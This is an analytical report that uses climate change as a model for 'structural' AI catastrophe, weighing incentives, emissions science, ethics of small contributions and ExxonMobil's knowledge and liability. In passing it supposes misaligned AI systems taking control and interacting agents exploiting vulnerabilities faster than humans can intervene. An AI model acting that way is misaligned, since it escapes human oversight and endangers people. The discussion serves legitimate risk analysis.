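# Climate change as a model for AI catastrophe without a villain

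## What the climate comparison claims about AI

Research on existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) asks whether AI systems could cause human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The best-known scenarios have a culprit, either a person who uses an AI system as a weapon or a system that pursues something other than what the people it should serve want, which researchers call misalignment. Climate change suggests another kind of scenario, since millions of people burn fuel for ordinary reasons and nobody wants the resulting warming. The machine learning researcher David Krueger wrote in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023) that he thought the large majority of existential risk ("x-risk") from AI was "structural", and added: "Like climate change."

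Structural risk is risk that arises from the incentives and environment in which actors choose, even when those actors are competent and mean well. Krueger contrasted it with a common division of AI dangers into accidents and misuse. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from machine learning systems, for instance when designers specify the wrong objective. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do harm. Krueger thinks neither word describes what he expects, because he expects people to deploy AI recklessly and ignore its externalities, the costs that fall on others. He considers this the default for any technology with large externalities unless regulation intervenes. He says "accident" suggests a surprise and excuses developers who "should have known better", while "misuse" suggests a supervillain. He writes that almost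 nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some existential risk in return for a large personal benefit.

He later added that he objects less to the two words than to treating them as the only options. What he calls "structural" risks can still include losing control of AI. For example, competitors may rush a badly tested system into use, and it may turn out to be misaligned.

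Much of the reply thread was a dispute over what "accident" means. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, said the word already suggests to him a painfully obvious risk that nobody mitigated, as in industrial accidents. Steven Byrnes, who also works on alignment, noted that the US presidential commission on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant assigned plenty of blame. He wanted to keep a word for the case in which an AI kills everyone and the people who switched it on did not want that, because newcomers tend to assume that someone must have wanted it. But he came to agree that "accident" and "misuse" are a poor pair of categories. His example was a war in which the generals on each side tell their AI to win, both systems do what the generals want, and humanity dies in the crossfire.

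Rohin Shah, another participant, objected that people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, whereas "structural" sounds to him as if no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point but still thought "structural" was often the better description, because the alternative leads people to think that developers just need to be more careful, when incentives will push them to be less so. Krueger's preferred word may therefore excuse people much as he says "accident" does.

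### Structure as a way of looking at risk

The idea of structural risk from AI dates from 2019, when Zwetsloot and Dafoe published *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). They observed that people who discuss accidents and misuse tend to look only at the last step in a causal chain, at the person who abused the technology or the system that behaved in unintended ways. Policy then focuses on that step too, through ethical guidelines and punishment of the guilty. Zwetsloot and Dafoe asked instead how AI changes people's incentives, and how existing incentives change the way people build and use AI.

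Their main example of AI's effect on incentives is nuclear deterrence. A state deters attack if it can strike back after being attacked. If AI makes it easier to track missiles and submarines, a state may fear losing that ability, and in a crisis even a government with purely defensive aims may feel pressure to escalate first. This could happen without any AI system malfunctioning or taking part in the fighting. Their older parallel is the railways of 1914. On one reading of the First World War, which historians still dispute, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, although the railways worked as their builders intended.

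Their example of how incentives affect AI is the Uber test car that killed someone in 2018. Commentators at first blamed the vision system. Later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting their unit.

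Both examples depend on asking how the risk would change if one agent behaved differently. If a kinder user or a more patient engineer would have averted the harm, the accident and misuse perspectives point to a good place to intervene. The structural perspective starts from situations in which the risk would stay roughly the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest that, with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the avalanche off. Their Uber case fits the structural perspective only in part. The car would probably have stopped in time if the engineers had left the brake on, but that decision would not have removed the competitive pressure on companies testing driverless cars.

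Climate change appears as an example only once and is not worked through. It is listed with segregation and war among bad outcomes that can come about "without anyone necessarily wanting or intending them". The avalanche is also an awkward stand-in for climate change, because one skier can release the whole slope, while emissions add up. Stopping ninety-nine out of a hundred equal emitters would prevent nearly all the emissions, but stopping ninety-nine out of a hundred skiers achieves little if the last one sets out. Some AI dangers look more like the avalanche, because a single release of an uncontrollable system might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Incentives may drive those dangers too, but the climate comparison fits them badly.

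*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), a forum post by Sam Clarke, written with Jess Whittlestone, makes the link to climate more explicit. Its first example of a technology that does harm while behaving as intended, and without any single actor deliberately misusing it, is the effect of fossil fuels on the climate. But the post mainly argues that any risk can be viewed from a structural perspective. The Uber crash involved some incompetence as well as bad incentives. A propagandist who floods the internet with machine-written falsehoods intends harm, but is also helped by the professional rewards that led researchers to publish the model. If incentives play some part in every risk, it may make no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. Clarke and Whittlestone would rather ask how much structural causes matter to a given risk, or how far a change in incentives would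 reduce it compared with other measures. They allow that one could define a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important, as long as one states that definition and accepts that the category's boundaries are vague.

This is hard to reconcile with "the large majority". Krueger recommends the 2022 post as a good primer, yet he opens with a claim about shares. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, later cited Krueger and Clarke together for the view that most AI risks are inherently structural, although Clarke had cautioned against claims of that form. On a charitable reading, Krueger means that bad incentives are a major cause of most of the routes to catastrophe that he finds plausible. That is a reasonable belief, and carelessness could also be a major cause of the same routes. In a later reply under his post, Clarke had come to think that the vocabulary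 mostly adds confusion. He wrote that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, and often through a complicated mixture of all three.

Counting published risks does not support the claim about shares either. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks that researchers have described in print, codes 35% of its entries as intentional, 35% as unintentional and 30% as "other". These figures show what researchers write about, not how likely each risk is. The coding also covers who acts, with what intent and when, but not incentives. An anonymous respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, had the same difficulty with the risks of many interacting AI agents, which are AI systems that take sequences of actions towards a goal with little human direction. The respondent described such interactions as "more a catalyst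 of other risks" than a risk of their own.

### Three senses of "no villain"

A harm without a villain may be one that no one intends, one for which no one can be held responsible, or one that no one could prevent alone. Writers on structural risk switch between these senses. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan for AI that matches or exceeds highly skilled people, uses all three. One passage describes structural risks as harms "that no human or AI intends", and a diagram uses the phrase "no single agent is at fault". Elsewhere, the paper describes them as harms that changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented.

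A case can meet one of these descriptions and not another. Nobody at Uber intended to kill anyone, but investigators could identify who had switched off the brake, and leaving it on would have prevented the death. Each of the propagandists intends to deceive, but if one stopped, readers would face about as much falsehood as before.

The question of blame causes the most trouble. *What we're missing*, a forum post that argues for more work on structural risks, defines them as risks in which many events add up to a bad outcome and no single person or deed "can be specifically blamed". Its classic example is crude oil. Political theorists call this diffusion of responsibility, where many actors contribute to a harm and none is uniquely accountable for it. They may still be accountable, because people can share the blame for something that none of them did alone.

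The law recognises degrees of fault between intent and accident. A reply under Clarke and Whittlestone's post lists five grades of culpability: intent, oblique intent (the harm is a known side effect), recklessness (the actor knows there is a chance of it), negligence (the actor should have known) and accident (no one could have expected the actor to know). A harm that nobody set out to cause can still fall under any of the three middle grades, and Krueger places AI developers there. He holds that a catastrophe would be unintended and driven by incentives, but denies that this clears anyone of blame. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell have since built a taxonomy of AI risks around accountability. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) takes a more lenient view, that organisations building AI may drift towards failure "not through negligence or malice" but through organisational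 dynamics that preceded earlier technological disasters. The climate comparison cannot settle which account is right, because that depends on what people inside the companies knew and what they could have done about it.

### The comparison as four claims

Once these senses are distinguished, the comparison comes down to four claims about how an AI catastrophe would happen, and evidence could count against each of them.

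1. The harm adds up from many small choices, each of which rewards whoever makes it.
2. No one who makes those choices intends the harm.
3. The damage arrives late and accumulates.
4. One actor's restraint is no remedy.

The first claim would be false if a single decision by one frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable AI models of its time) were enough to cause a catastrophe. The second claim is the easiest to accept, but the grades of culpability show that it settles the least.

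The third claim is that harm from AI would accumulate slowly, as it does in the atmosphere, where carbon dioxide goes on warming the planet long after the fuel is burned. Researchers call a risk accumulative if it builds up from many smaller harms rather than one decisive event. Accumulation need not be smooth, since it can bring a system to a tipping point, where a small further change moves it into a different state that is hard to reverse. Shah and colleagues include slowness in their definition of structural risks, whose causes extend over long enough that "in principle there is plenty of time to counteract" them. But a comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives multi-agent dynamics as the chief worry because agents may coordinate and exploit vulnerabilities faster than humans can intervene. If that is right, a harm can be structural without being slow, and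 the third claim does not follow from the others.

The fourth claim is Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, and a small calculation shows how it can hold among sensible people. Imagine 100 firms. Each can take an action that earns it 5 and does damage worth 10, spread evenly across all 100 firms, including itself. A firm that acts bears only 0.1 of its own damage, so it gains 4.9. The gain is the same however many others act, because the firm bears its share of their damage either way. So every firm acts, and each earns 5, bears 10 in total damage, and ends at −5. Had they all abstained, each would have ended at zero. Economists and political scientists call this a collective action problem, in which each actor gains by a choice that leaves everyone worse off when all make it.

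If one firm holds back out of conscience, its result drops from minus 5 to minus 9.9, while the other 99 each improve by 0.1 and total damage falls by 1%. If 51 firms agree to abstain and the other 49 carry on, the members of the pact end at minus 4.9, slightly better than if everyone had acted. However, each member would gain another 4.9 by breaking the pact, so someone has to enforce it. A tax of 5 on the action would also work, since acting would then leave a firm 0.1 worse off than abstaining.

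The result depends on who bears the damage. Suppose the same damage falls on 1,000 parties, only 100 of them firms. When every firm acts, each party loses 1, which leaves each firm 4 ahead and each of the 900 bystanders 1 behind. The net loss is still 500, but the firms no longer have a collective action problem, because they would gain nothing from an agreement to stop. They are imposing an externality, and the pressure to stop must come from the people harmed. Human extinction would resemble the first version, since developers would die with everyone else. A slow loss of jobs or political influence might resemble the second.

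The number of actors also matters. With five firms, each bears 2 units of the damage it causes and still comes out 3 ahead by acting, but a single firm that abstains removes a fifth of the total damage. Only a few companies build frontier models, so the claim that there is "no remedy through one actor's restraint" is harder to defend for them than for drivers or households. The claim is easier to defend if rivals take up the work that the cautious company gives up.

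### What an analogy can show

One real case is enough to show that a catastrophe does not require a madman or a malevolent machine. The hundred firms and the climate both show that ordinary actors responding to ordinary rewards can do great damage together.

How likely AI is to cause such harm is a separate question. If each action did damage worth 4 instead of 10, each firm would finish 1 ahead when all 100 acted, so there would be no tragedy. Yet the decision would look almost the same to a single firm, which would net 4.96 instead of 4.9 by acting. Races between developers and pressure to cut corners are therefore evidence that people will act, but very little evidence of how much damage the actions do. Scientists can measure the damage from climate change and trace it to emissions, whereas the size of the damage is the main thing in dispute for AI.

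The conclusion also depends partly on the choice of precedent. Kilian uses fossil fuels to show how a technology can reshape societies through long indirect chains, and remarks that all general-purpose technologies, including electricity and the personal computer, have cascading effects. A comparison with the personal computer would hardly lead anyone to predict extinction. When a commenter compared AI with guns, which cause accidents, crimes and wars that call for different remedies, Krueger answered that AI is "highly non-analogous with guns". He gave no reason there for thinking that the climate is a closer match.

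*What we're missing* draws another lesson from fossil fuels. In the nineteenth century, the economist William Stanley Jevons worried that Britain would run out of coal, and so never asked what would happen if it kept burning it. The post suggests that people concerned with misuse and misalignment today may be similarly fixated on the first obstacle they see. The warning is fair, but it applies to the climate comparison too, since people who expect AI to go wrong as fossil fuels did are also reasoning from the danger they know best.

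## Greenhouse gas emissions: how small choices become large, delayed harm

Carbon dioxide, the main driver of climate change, comes mostly from burning coal, oil and gas. It warms the planet by absorbing heat that would otherwise escape to space. It stays in the air long enough for winds to carry it around the globe, so the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, counts it among the "well-mixed" greenhouse gases. A tonne released in Perth has the same effect on Paris as a tonne released in Paris. Much soot, by contrast, falls near its chimney, so cleaner air gives a city its own reason to ban coal fires. A city that cuts its carbon dioxide pays for the cuts itself but shares the climate benefit with everyone on Earth.

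Carbon dioxide also accumulates. Plants, soils and oceans absorb part of each year's emissions, and the rest stays in the atmosphere, some of it for thousands of years. The IPCC put the absorbed share at about 56% over six decades. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), the Australian national science agency's summary of an international team's annual accounts, gives 49% for the past decade. A small cut in emissions therefore slows the build-up but doesn't stop it or remove the carbon dioxide already in the atmosphere.

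The resulting warming is roughly proportional to all the carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted. This is less obvious than it sounds, because each tonne added to the air traps slightly less heat than the one before. But the land and oceans also absorb a shrinking share of emissions as the total mounts, and the two effects roughly cancel. In its 2021 report on the physical science, the IPCC gives a best estimate of 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C. The sums for one tonne and for the world's expected emissions in 2026, 43.3 billion tonnes, are short:

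- One tonne: 0.45°C ÷ 1,000,000,000,000 = 0.00000000000045°C.
- One year of world emissions: 0.45°C × 43.3 ÷ 1,000 = about 0.02°C.

No thermometer could detect the first amount. Fifty years at the second rate would add about 1°C. The same calculation for the 2,390 billion tonnes people emitted between 1850 and 2019 gives 1.08°C, close to the warming that scientists had attributed to human activity by then. The match is partly coincidence, because the warming attributed to human activity also includes the effects of other gases that warm the planet and airborne particles that cool it.

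Because the relationship is nearly linear, a tonne adds about the same warming whatever everyone else emits, just as each of the hundred firms did the same damage however many others acted. The benefit of an emitter's restraint is therefore proportional to the emissions it cuts. China produces 32% of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. If it alone stopped tomorrow, carbon dioxide would warm the world by about 0.014°C a year instead of 0.02°C. This would slow warming substantially but not stop it. For the climate, then, "no remedy through one actor's restraint" means that one actor's restraint helps but is not enough.

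Damage probably rises faster than temperature. Crops, buildings and human bodies cope with small departures from their usual conditions, but much less well with large ones. Some parts of the climate system may also have tipping points, and the IPCC has high confidence that such abrupt changes become more likely with more warming. A tonne emitted now may therefore do more harm than a tonne emitted in 1950, even though it adds about the same heat.

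### Where the delay comes from

Part of the delay is physical, but the air warms fairly quickly. *Maximum warming occurs about one decade after a carbon dioxide emission* (Ricke and Caldeira, 2014) estimates that most of the warming from a single release occurs within about ten years. That warming persists for centuries, although temperatures would roughly level off once net carbon dioxide emissions reached zero. Ice sheets and the deep ocean respond much more slowly. The IPCC projects, with low confidence, that sea level will rise 2 to 3 metres over the next 2,000 years if warming stops at 1.5°C, and 19 to 22 metres if it reaches 5°C.

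A second delay comes from equipment. Power stations and steelworks can run for forty years or more, and an owner who has already paid for one will keep it going as long as sales cover fuel and upkeep, even if it would no longer be worth building. *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target* (Tong et al., 2019) estimates that the world's existing equipment would emit about 658 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2018 onwards if its owners ran it as they had in the past. At the IPCC's rate, this would cause 0.3°C of warming.

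Politics, not ignorance, accounts for the rest of the delay. The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990 and governments signed a climate treaty two years later, yet more than two-fifths of the carbon dioxide that people emitted between 1850 and 2019 dates from 1990 or later. In September 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) announced that the world would miss the 1.5°C limit that governments aimed for in the 2015 Paris Agreement. "Obviously, we have climate procrastinated," its director, Inger Andersen, told reporters (Anderson, 2026, *World Has No Realistic Path to Meet 1.5ºC Warming Target, UN Declares*).

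Only the physical lag is specific to the climate. The other two lags could slow the response to any technology that people build into expensive systems and come to rely on, even if its harms arrived within days.

### Emissions and warming in 2026

The Global Carbon Budget projects that emissions from fossil fuels will fall by 0.4% in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes, with a margin of error from a fall of 1.5% to a rise of 0.6%. Emissions from deforestation and other land-use changes are rising, which raises the total from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes.

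If fossil emissions fall in 2026, it will be the first time since the pandemic year of 2020. The war in Iran and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz made oil expensive, and Corinne Le Quéré, a climate scientist at the University of East Anglia, expects a rebound "when the oil tensions go away", according to Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026). Emissions grew again after earlier small falls in 1974, 1981, 1992, 1998 and 2009, all of which came with some economic disruption, according to The Indian Express' *CO2 emissions from fossil fuels projected to decline in 2026* (2026).

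The longer trend is more encouraging. Total carbon dioxide emissions grew by 0.3% a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7% a year in the decade before, and CSIRO counts 40 economies that cut their fossil emissions significantly while still growing. But total emissions are still rising, and even flat emissions would keep adding to the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere.

*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster et al., 2026) puts human-caused warming at 1.37°C in 2025, increasing by 0.27°C per decade. Carbon dioxide emissions at the current rate account for about 0.2°C of that decadal increase. Other greenhouse gases add to it, as does cleaner air, which contains fewer particles that reflect sunlight.

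Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports that UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2026* projects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 if current policies continue, 2.6°C if countries carry out their pledges and make similar efforts afterwards, and about 2.1°C if they also meet their net-zero targets. Even on the lowest path UNEP considers, warming peaks at 1.7°C to 1.8°C around mid-century. That path requires countries to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035, but their pledges amount to cuts of 11% to 15%.

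A year earlier, UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) projected the same 2.8°C under current policies but only 2.3°C to 2.5°C under the pledges. NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026) reported that Anne Olhoff, a co-author of the new edition, attributed the worse outlook to the withdrawal of the United States from the Paris Agreement and to higher estimates of past emissions. Projections like these are uncertain by more than a few tenths of a degree. UNEP's September report projected 2.6°C under current policies.

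### Whether one person's emissions harm anyone

A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by less than a trillionth of a degree, so it is unclear whether the person who emits it harms anybody. In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued that driving a petrol-hungry car for fun on a sunny Sunday afternoon does not. He reasoned that climate change will happen whether or not he takes the drive, and that the drive would not cause it if other people were not emitting too. He compared the drive to pouring a quart of water into a river that is already going to flood a town downstream. He considered many moral principles, including rules against causing harm and against doing what one would not want everyone to do, and found none that clearly forbids the drive. He concluded that governments have the duty to stop climate change, and that citizens should press for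 laws that would end such drives.

In *How Harmful Are the Average American's Greenhouse Gas Emissions?* (2011), John Nolt estimated that an average American's lifetime emissions make up about one two-billionth of the emissions causing climate change. If climate change seriously harms or kills four billion people over the next thousand years, an equal share of that harm is two people. Nolt's final estimate was "one or two" people. John Broome, in *Climate Matters* (2012), estimated that a lifetime of emissions in a rich country destroys more than six months of healthy human life. Both estimates are very rough. Nolt's is much higher, probably in large part because he counted a thousand years of victims and included serious suffering as well as death.

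In *Climate Change and Individual Responsibility* (2011), Avram Hiller scaled Nolt's estimate down to a single Sunday drive and concluded that the drive can be expected to ruin someone's afternoon. We can check this against Bressler (2021), who calculated in *The mortality cost of carbon* that 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide cause one additional death by 2100, counting only deaths from temperature. A drive that burns 20 litres of petrol emits about 46 kilograms, or about one hundred-thousandth of the amount that causes a death. If each death takes away ten years of life, the drive takes a little under an hour. Bressler's main scenario has much more warming than UNEP now expects, so the true loss from heat alone may be smaller, but he also left out deaths from floods, hunger and war.

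These are averages, and Sinnott-Armstrong could reply that most individual drives may still do no harm, because climate damage may increase only in steps. Suppose that each additional million tonnes did a fixed amount of damage when the millionth tonne arrived. A driver who did not know how close the next step was would have a one-in-a-million chance, per tonne emitted, of triggering all of that damage. The expected harm would be the same as if every tonne did its small share. Philosophers have objected to this argument in other settings, such as shopping, where one customer's choice may change how much stock a supermarket wastes without changing how much a farm produces. Scientists know of no comparable buffer in the atmosphere, and the nearly linear relationship between emissions and temperature suggests that there isn't one.

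Broome's *Against Denialism* (2019) describes the physical effects of a single drive. Weather is chaotic, so even a small release of greenhouse gas will in time change where storms form all over the world, preventing some deadly storms and causing others. Nobody will ever be able to trace a death or a rescue to the drive, but it also warms the planet very slightly, which makes harm more likely than benefit. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong's *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?* (2018) denies that one drive causes any harm, on the grounds that climate change emerges only from emissions on a huge scale.

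Broome's argument is stronger, because if no single drive contributed anything, the warming from a billion drives would be hard to explain. Sinnott-Armstrong's practical advice still holds, since a driver who helps to change the law will prevent far more harm than one who stays at home. The pleasure or usefulness of an activity may also justify a tiny expected harm, as people assume whenever they drive past a pedestrian despite the small risk of hitting them.

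The same reasoning could show that a small contribution to a dangerous development in AI is not innocent merely because it is small. But Nolt, Broome and Bressler all relied on estimates of the harm climate change does, and the corresponding estimates for AI are disputed.

### Why the problem defeats ordinary ethics

People know that each tonne of greenhouse gas does harm, but they have not stopped emitting it. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner explained why in his 2006 article *A Perfect Moral Storm*, which he expanded into a book in 2011. The title comes from the story of a fishing boat caught where several storms met.

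Stephen Gardiner calls one part of the climate problem a "global storm". People and countries all over the world cause climate change, and its effects fall elsewhere. This is a collective action problem in which no single agent controls the outcome and no world government can make everyone comply. Under the Paris Agreement, for example, countries choose their own pledges and can leave. After the United States left, UNEP removed the American pledge from its calculations, and the gap between what countries had promised and what their policies would deliver appeared to narrow. The Mail & Guardian reports that hardly any of this change came from stronger climate policy.

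Gardiner considered another storm, the one between generations, to be worse. A variation on the firms example shows why. Suppose each generation can take an action that earns it 5 and costs the next generation 10. If all of them act, the first ends at plus 5 and every later one at minus 5. If all abstain, everyone ends at zero. The later generations would sign a pact to abstain, but only the first can start it, and the first would lose by it. The hundred firms could all gain from an agreement, but here the generation that could prevent the harm gains nothing by doing so, and those who will suffer cannot punish it or offer it anything in return. By the time the second generation gets its turn, the first has already done its damage, and the second faces the same temptation.

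Gardiner's third storm is theoretical. Our best moral and political theories deal poorly with questions such as what we owe to people whose existence depends on our choices, or how to act under deep scientific uncertainty. He argued that the storms together leave people open to what he called moral corruption. Those who benefit from delay have reason to accept weak arguments for it, dwell on remaining doubts, and mistake a distant promise for action, and all of this can happen without anyone lying.

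This account fits the climate very well, but it doesn't apply to every technology. The intergenerational storm depends on a long gap between benefit and harm. If AI did its worst damage within ten or twenty years, most of the people now deciding how to build it would still be alive.

### How severe climate change could be

Because this report uses climate change as a model for existential catastrophe, it matters whether climate change could itself be one. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp et al., 2022) argued that researchers had barely studied this question and had paid too little attention to warming of 3°C or more, although prudent planning must consider the worst cases as well as the likely ones. In one projection, about two billion people would live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by 2070, compared with about 30 million when the paper was published. Kemp and colleagues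 worried most that famine, extreme weather, disease and war could make one another worse, and that failures could spread from one country to the next. If societies were fragile enough, this could happen without extreme warming. They proposed a research programme on mass death, social collapse and extinction, but did not estimate how likely these are.

Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie argued in a reply letter, *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understudied nor overstated* (2022), that scientists had studied extreme cases a great deal, often by assuming far higher emissions than the world is likely to produce. Kemp and his co-authors answered that low emissions do not rule out high warming, because the climate may be more sensitive than expected. The IPCC gives some support to both sides. It does not rule out an abrupt collapse of ocean currents or unusually fast melting in Antarctica,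 but it has medium confidence that the main system of Atlantic currents will not collapse abruptly before 2100.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change within a century was about 1 in 1,000. He looked for ways warming could kill everyone or permanently end civilisation, and found none that seemed likely. He wrote that even with 20°C of warming, many coastal areas would never become too hot and humid for people to survive outdoors. His estimate largely reflects the possibility that scientists have missed something. John Halstead gave a lower estimate in *Climate Change & Longtermism* (2022). His best guess for the indirect risk, for instance through war and political breakdown, was about 1 in 100,000, and he struggled to construct a case for putting it above 1 in 1,000.

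Such numbers are judgements, not measurements, and one could reasonably put the risk several times higher than Ord did. Kemp and colleagues are right that cascading failures are the hardest part to assess, and an argument based on places becoming too hot to live in barely addresses them. Still, nobody in this dispute has described a convincing route from 2.8°C of warming to human extinction. Climate change looks like a grave and partly irreversible disaster that humanity will probably survive.

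Climate change is therefore a limited model, since it provides no example of ordinary incentives ending in extinction. In the same book, Ord put the risk from AI at 1 in 10, a hundred times his figure for climate change, chiefly because misaligned systems might take control from humanity. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone through accumulated, rewarding choices still has to explain why the result would be so much worse than warming, and the climate comparison doesn't explain this.

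Climate change is a better model for a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. According to Anderson, UNEP's researchers warn that bringing warming back down to 1.5°C would not restore lost species or stop the seas from rising, and that a decade of warming at the current rate could take 50 years to reverse. Climate change shows, on a smaller scale, how people can reach an irreversible result through steps that each seemed tolerable at the time.

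The difference in severity also changes the incentives. A coal merchant in 1950 could expect to die before the worst consequences, which would fall mainly on other people. AI developers would die in an extinction that came within their lifetimes, so any who took the danger seriously would have a selfish reason to want all developers to stop. If developers carry on regardless, the reason must be something other than Gardiner's gap between generations, such as doubt about the danger or the belief that a rival will build the same system anyway.

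## Fossil fuel companies: identifiable actors behind a shared harm

The fossil fuels that billions of people burn come from a much smaller number of organisations. The Carbon Majors database, started by the researcher Richard Heede and now hosted by the think tank InfluenceMap, assigns emissions to the producers of the coal, oil, gas or cement that caused them. It uses company records of each producer's output to estimate how much carbon dioxide and methane the fuel released, both during production and when customers burned it.

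Counted this way, emissions look much more concentrated. Inside Climate News' *Half of Fossil Fuel Carbon Emissions in 2024 Came From 32 Companies* reports that 38 companies had accounted for half of the world's fossil carbon dioxide five years earlier. Since the Industrial Revolution, 22 producers have accounted for a third of all such emissions. The five largest emitters in 2024 were all state-controlled (Saudi Aramco, Coal India, China's CHN Energy, the National Iranian Oil Company and Gazprom) and accounted for 18% of the total, compared with 5.5% for ExxonMobil, Chevron, Shell, ConocoPhillips and BP. Yet most lawsuits have targeted Western oil companies, according to Eco-Business' *Asian state-owned companies dominate global carbon emissions*.

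Assigning emissions to the producer is a convention. One could also assign the emissions from a litre of petrol to the driver who burned it or to the country where she lives, and adding those totals would count the same emissions more than once. The database therefore does not establish who is to blame, but it does identify a few dozen organisations whose decisions matter far more than any household's. Some of them understood early on what their products would do to the climate.

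### What ExxonMobil knew

In 2015, journalists uncovered internal documents showing that Exxon's scientists had warned executives about global warming since at least 1977. In *Assessing ExxonMobil’s global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) tested how accurate those warnings were. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by company scientists, and found 16 temperature projections published or circulated between 1977 and 2003. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of these, usually with academic colleagues, and had taken the other four from outside research.

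Supran and colleagues compared each projection with the temperatures recorded from its publication until 2019. They called a projection accurate if statistical noise and the model's own stated uncertainty could explain the difference between the projected and observed trends. Ten of the 16 passed. Of the other six, four projected too little warming and two too much. A projection can also fail because its authors understood the climate well but guessed future emissions wrongly. When Supran and colleagues adjusted for this, 12 passed. Their headline figure for the share of accurate projections ranges from 63% to 83%, depending on the test and on whether several scenarios from one graph count separately.

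Wide error bars make this test easier to pass, so a skill score is a useful second check. It compares a projection's errors with the errors from assuming that temperatures would not change. A perfect projection scores 100%, and one that does worse than assuming no change scores below zero. ExxonMobil's projections averaged 67%. The projections that NASA scientist James Hansen presented to the US Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%. On average, ExxonMobil's scientists projected 0.20°C of warming per decade, almost the same as the 0.19°C in independent models of the period.

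The company's public statements were very different. A 1988 internal memo described a strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. In 1999 Lee Raymond, the chief executive, said that climate projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". In a 2005 television interview he mentioned sunspots and the wobble of the Earth. His successor, Rex Tillerson, called the models "not competent" in 2013. But the uncertainty in the company's own projections was about 21%, close to the 16% in academic ones, and none of its scientists had suggested that human-caused warming would not occur. They had estimated that this warming would be detectable by about 2000. The IPCC announced its detection in 1995, yet in 2004 ExxonMobil was still saying that scientific uncertainty limited its ability to judge the human role.

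Two of the three authors disclose that they have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, and ExxonMobil has disputed the wider accusation that it knew about the danger and hid it. The comparison itself is easy to check, because it sets old graphs beside temperature records. Much of the knowledge was not secret, which is a more serious qualification. Five of the 12 documents containing projections were publicly available scientific papers, and governments had the IPCC's first report in 1990. ExxonMobil's denials can't explain the whole delay in cutting emissions, and Supran and colleagues did not try to measure how much the denials contributed.

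Nothing in this evidence suggests that anyone at Exxon wanted a hotter planet, so it is fair to say that no one intended climate change. In the legal grades of culpability, the warming comes closest to a known side effect or a risk that the company knowingly took. But executives chose to make the public statements, so it is much less fair to say that no one intended to delay action against climate change.

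### Tracing damage to a producer

Knowledge alone does not make a company liable. Before awarding damages, courts often ask whether the claimant would have been injured "but for" the defendant's actions. This is hard to answer because carbon dioxide from every source mixes in the atmosphere.

Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, remove one company's emissions at a time from a simulated history to estimate how much that company contributed to warming. For Chevron, they run a simple climate model with all the world's emissions, then again without those from Chevron's products. The second run is about 0.025°C cooler in 2020. Chevron's production led to about 52 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 1920 and 2020, and the IPCC's rate of warming per tonne gives a similar figure of 0.023°C.

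They then use more detailed climate models to estimate how much this warming raised the temperature of the five hottest days of the year in each region. Finally, they estimate the resulting economic losses using a statistical relationship between extreme heat and economic growth. In tropical regions, each additional degree on those five days lowers growth by more than one percentage point, although economies recover the loss within two or three years. Temperate regions lose much less.

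By this method, Chevron's emissions caused $1.98 trillion of heat damage worldwide between 1991 and 2020, with a 90% range of $0.79 trillion to $3.57 trillion. The total for 111 producers is $28 trillion, with a range of $12 trillion to $49 trillion. The link from emissions to temperature is the strongest part of the calculation. The link from temperature to income is weaker because it applies an average relationship to many different places. This matters most for single events such as the 2010 Russian heatwave, where the range for Chevron runs from a gain of about $1 billion to a loss of $7.7 billion. The figures also leave out both the harm from floods, storms and rising seas and the benefits of cheap energy.

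The damage attributed to a company also depends on the year from which its emissions are counted. A producer responsible for 5% of global emissions caused $4.2 trillion of heat damage if its emissions are counted from 1850, $3.3 trillion from 1977, when Exxon's first successful projection appeared, and $2.5 trillion from 1990. A court would have to decide when a company should have known about the harm, so evidence like that of Supran and colleagues would affect the size of the award as well as whether the company is liable.

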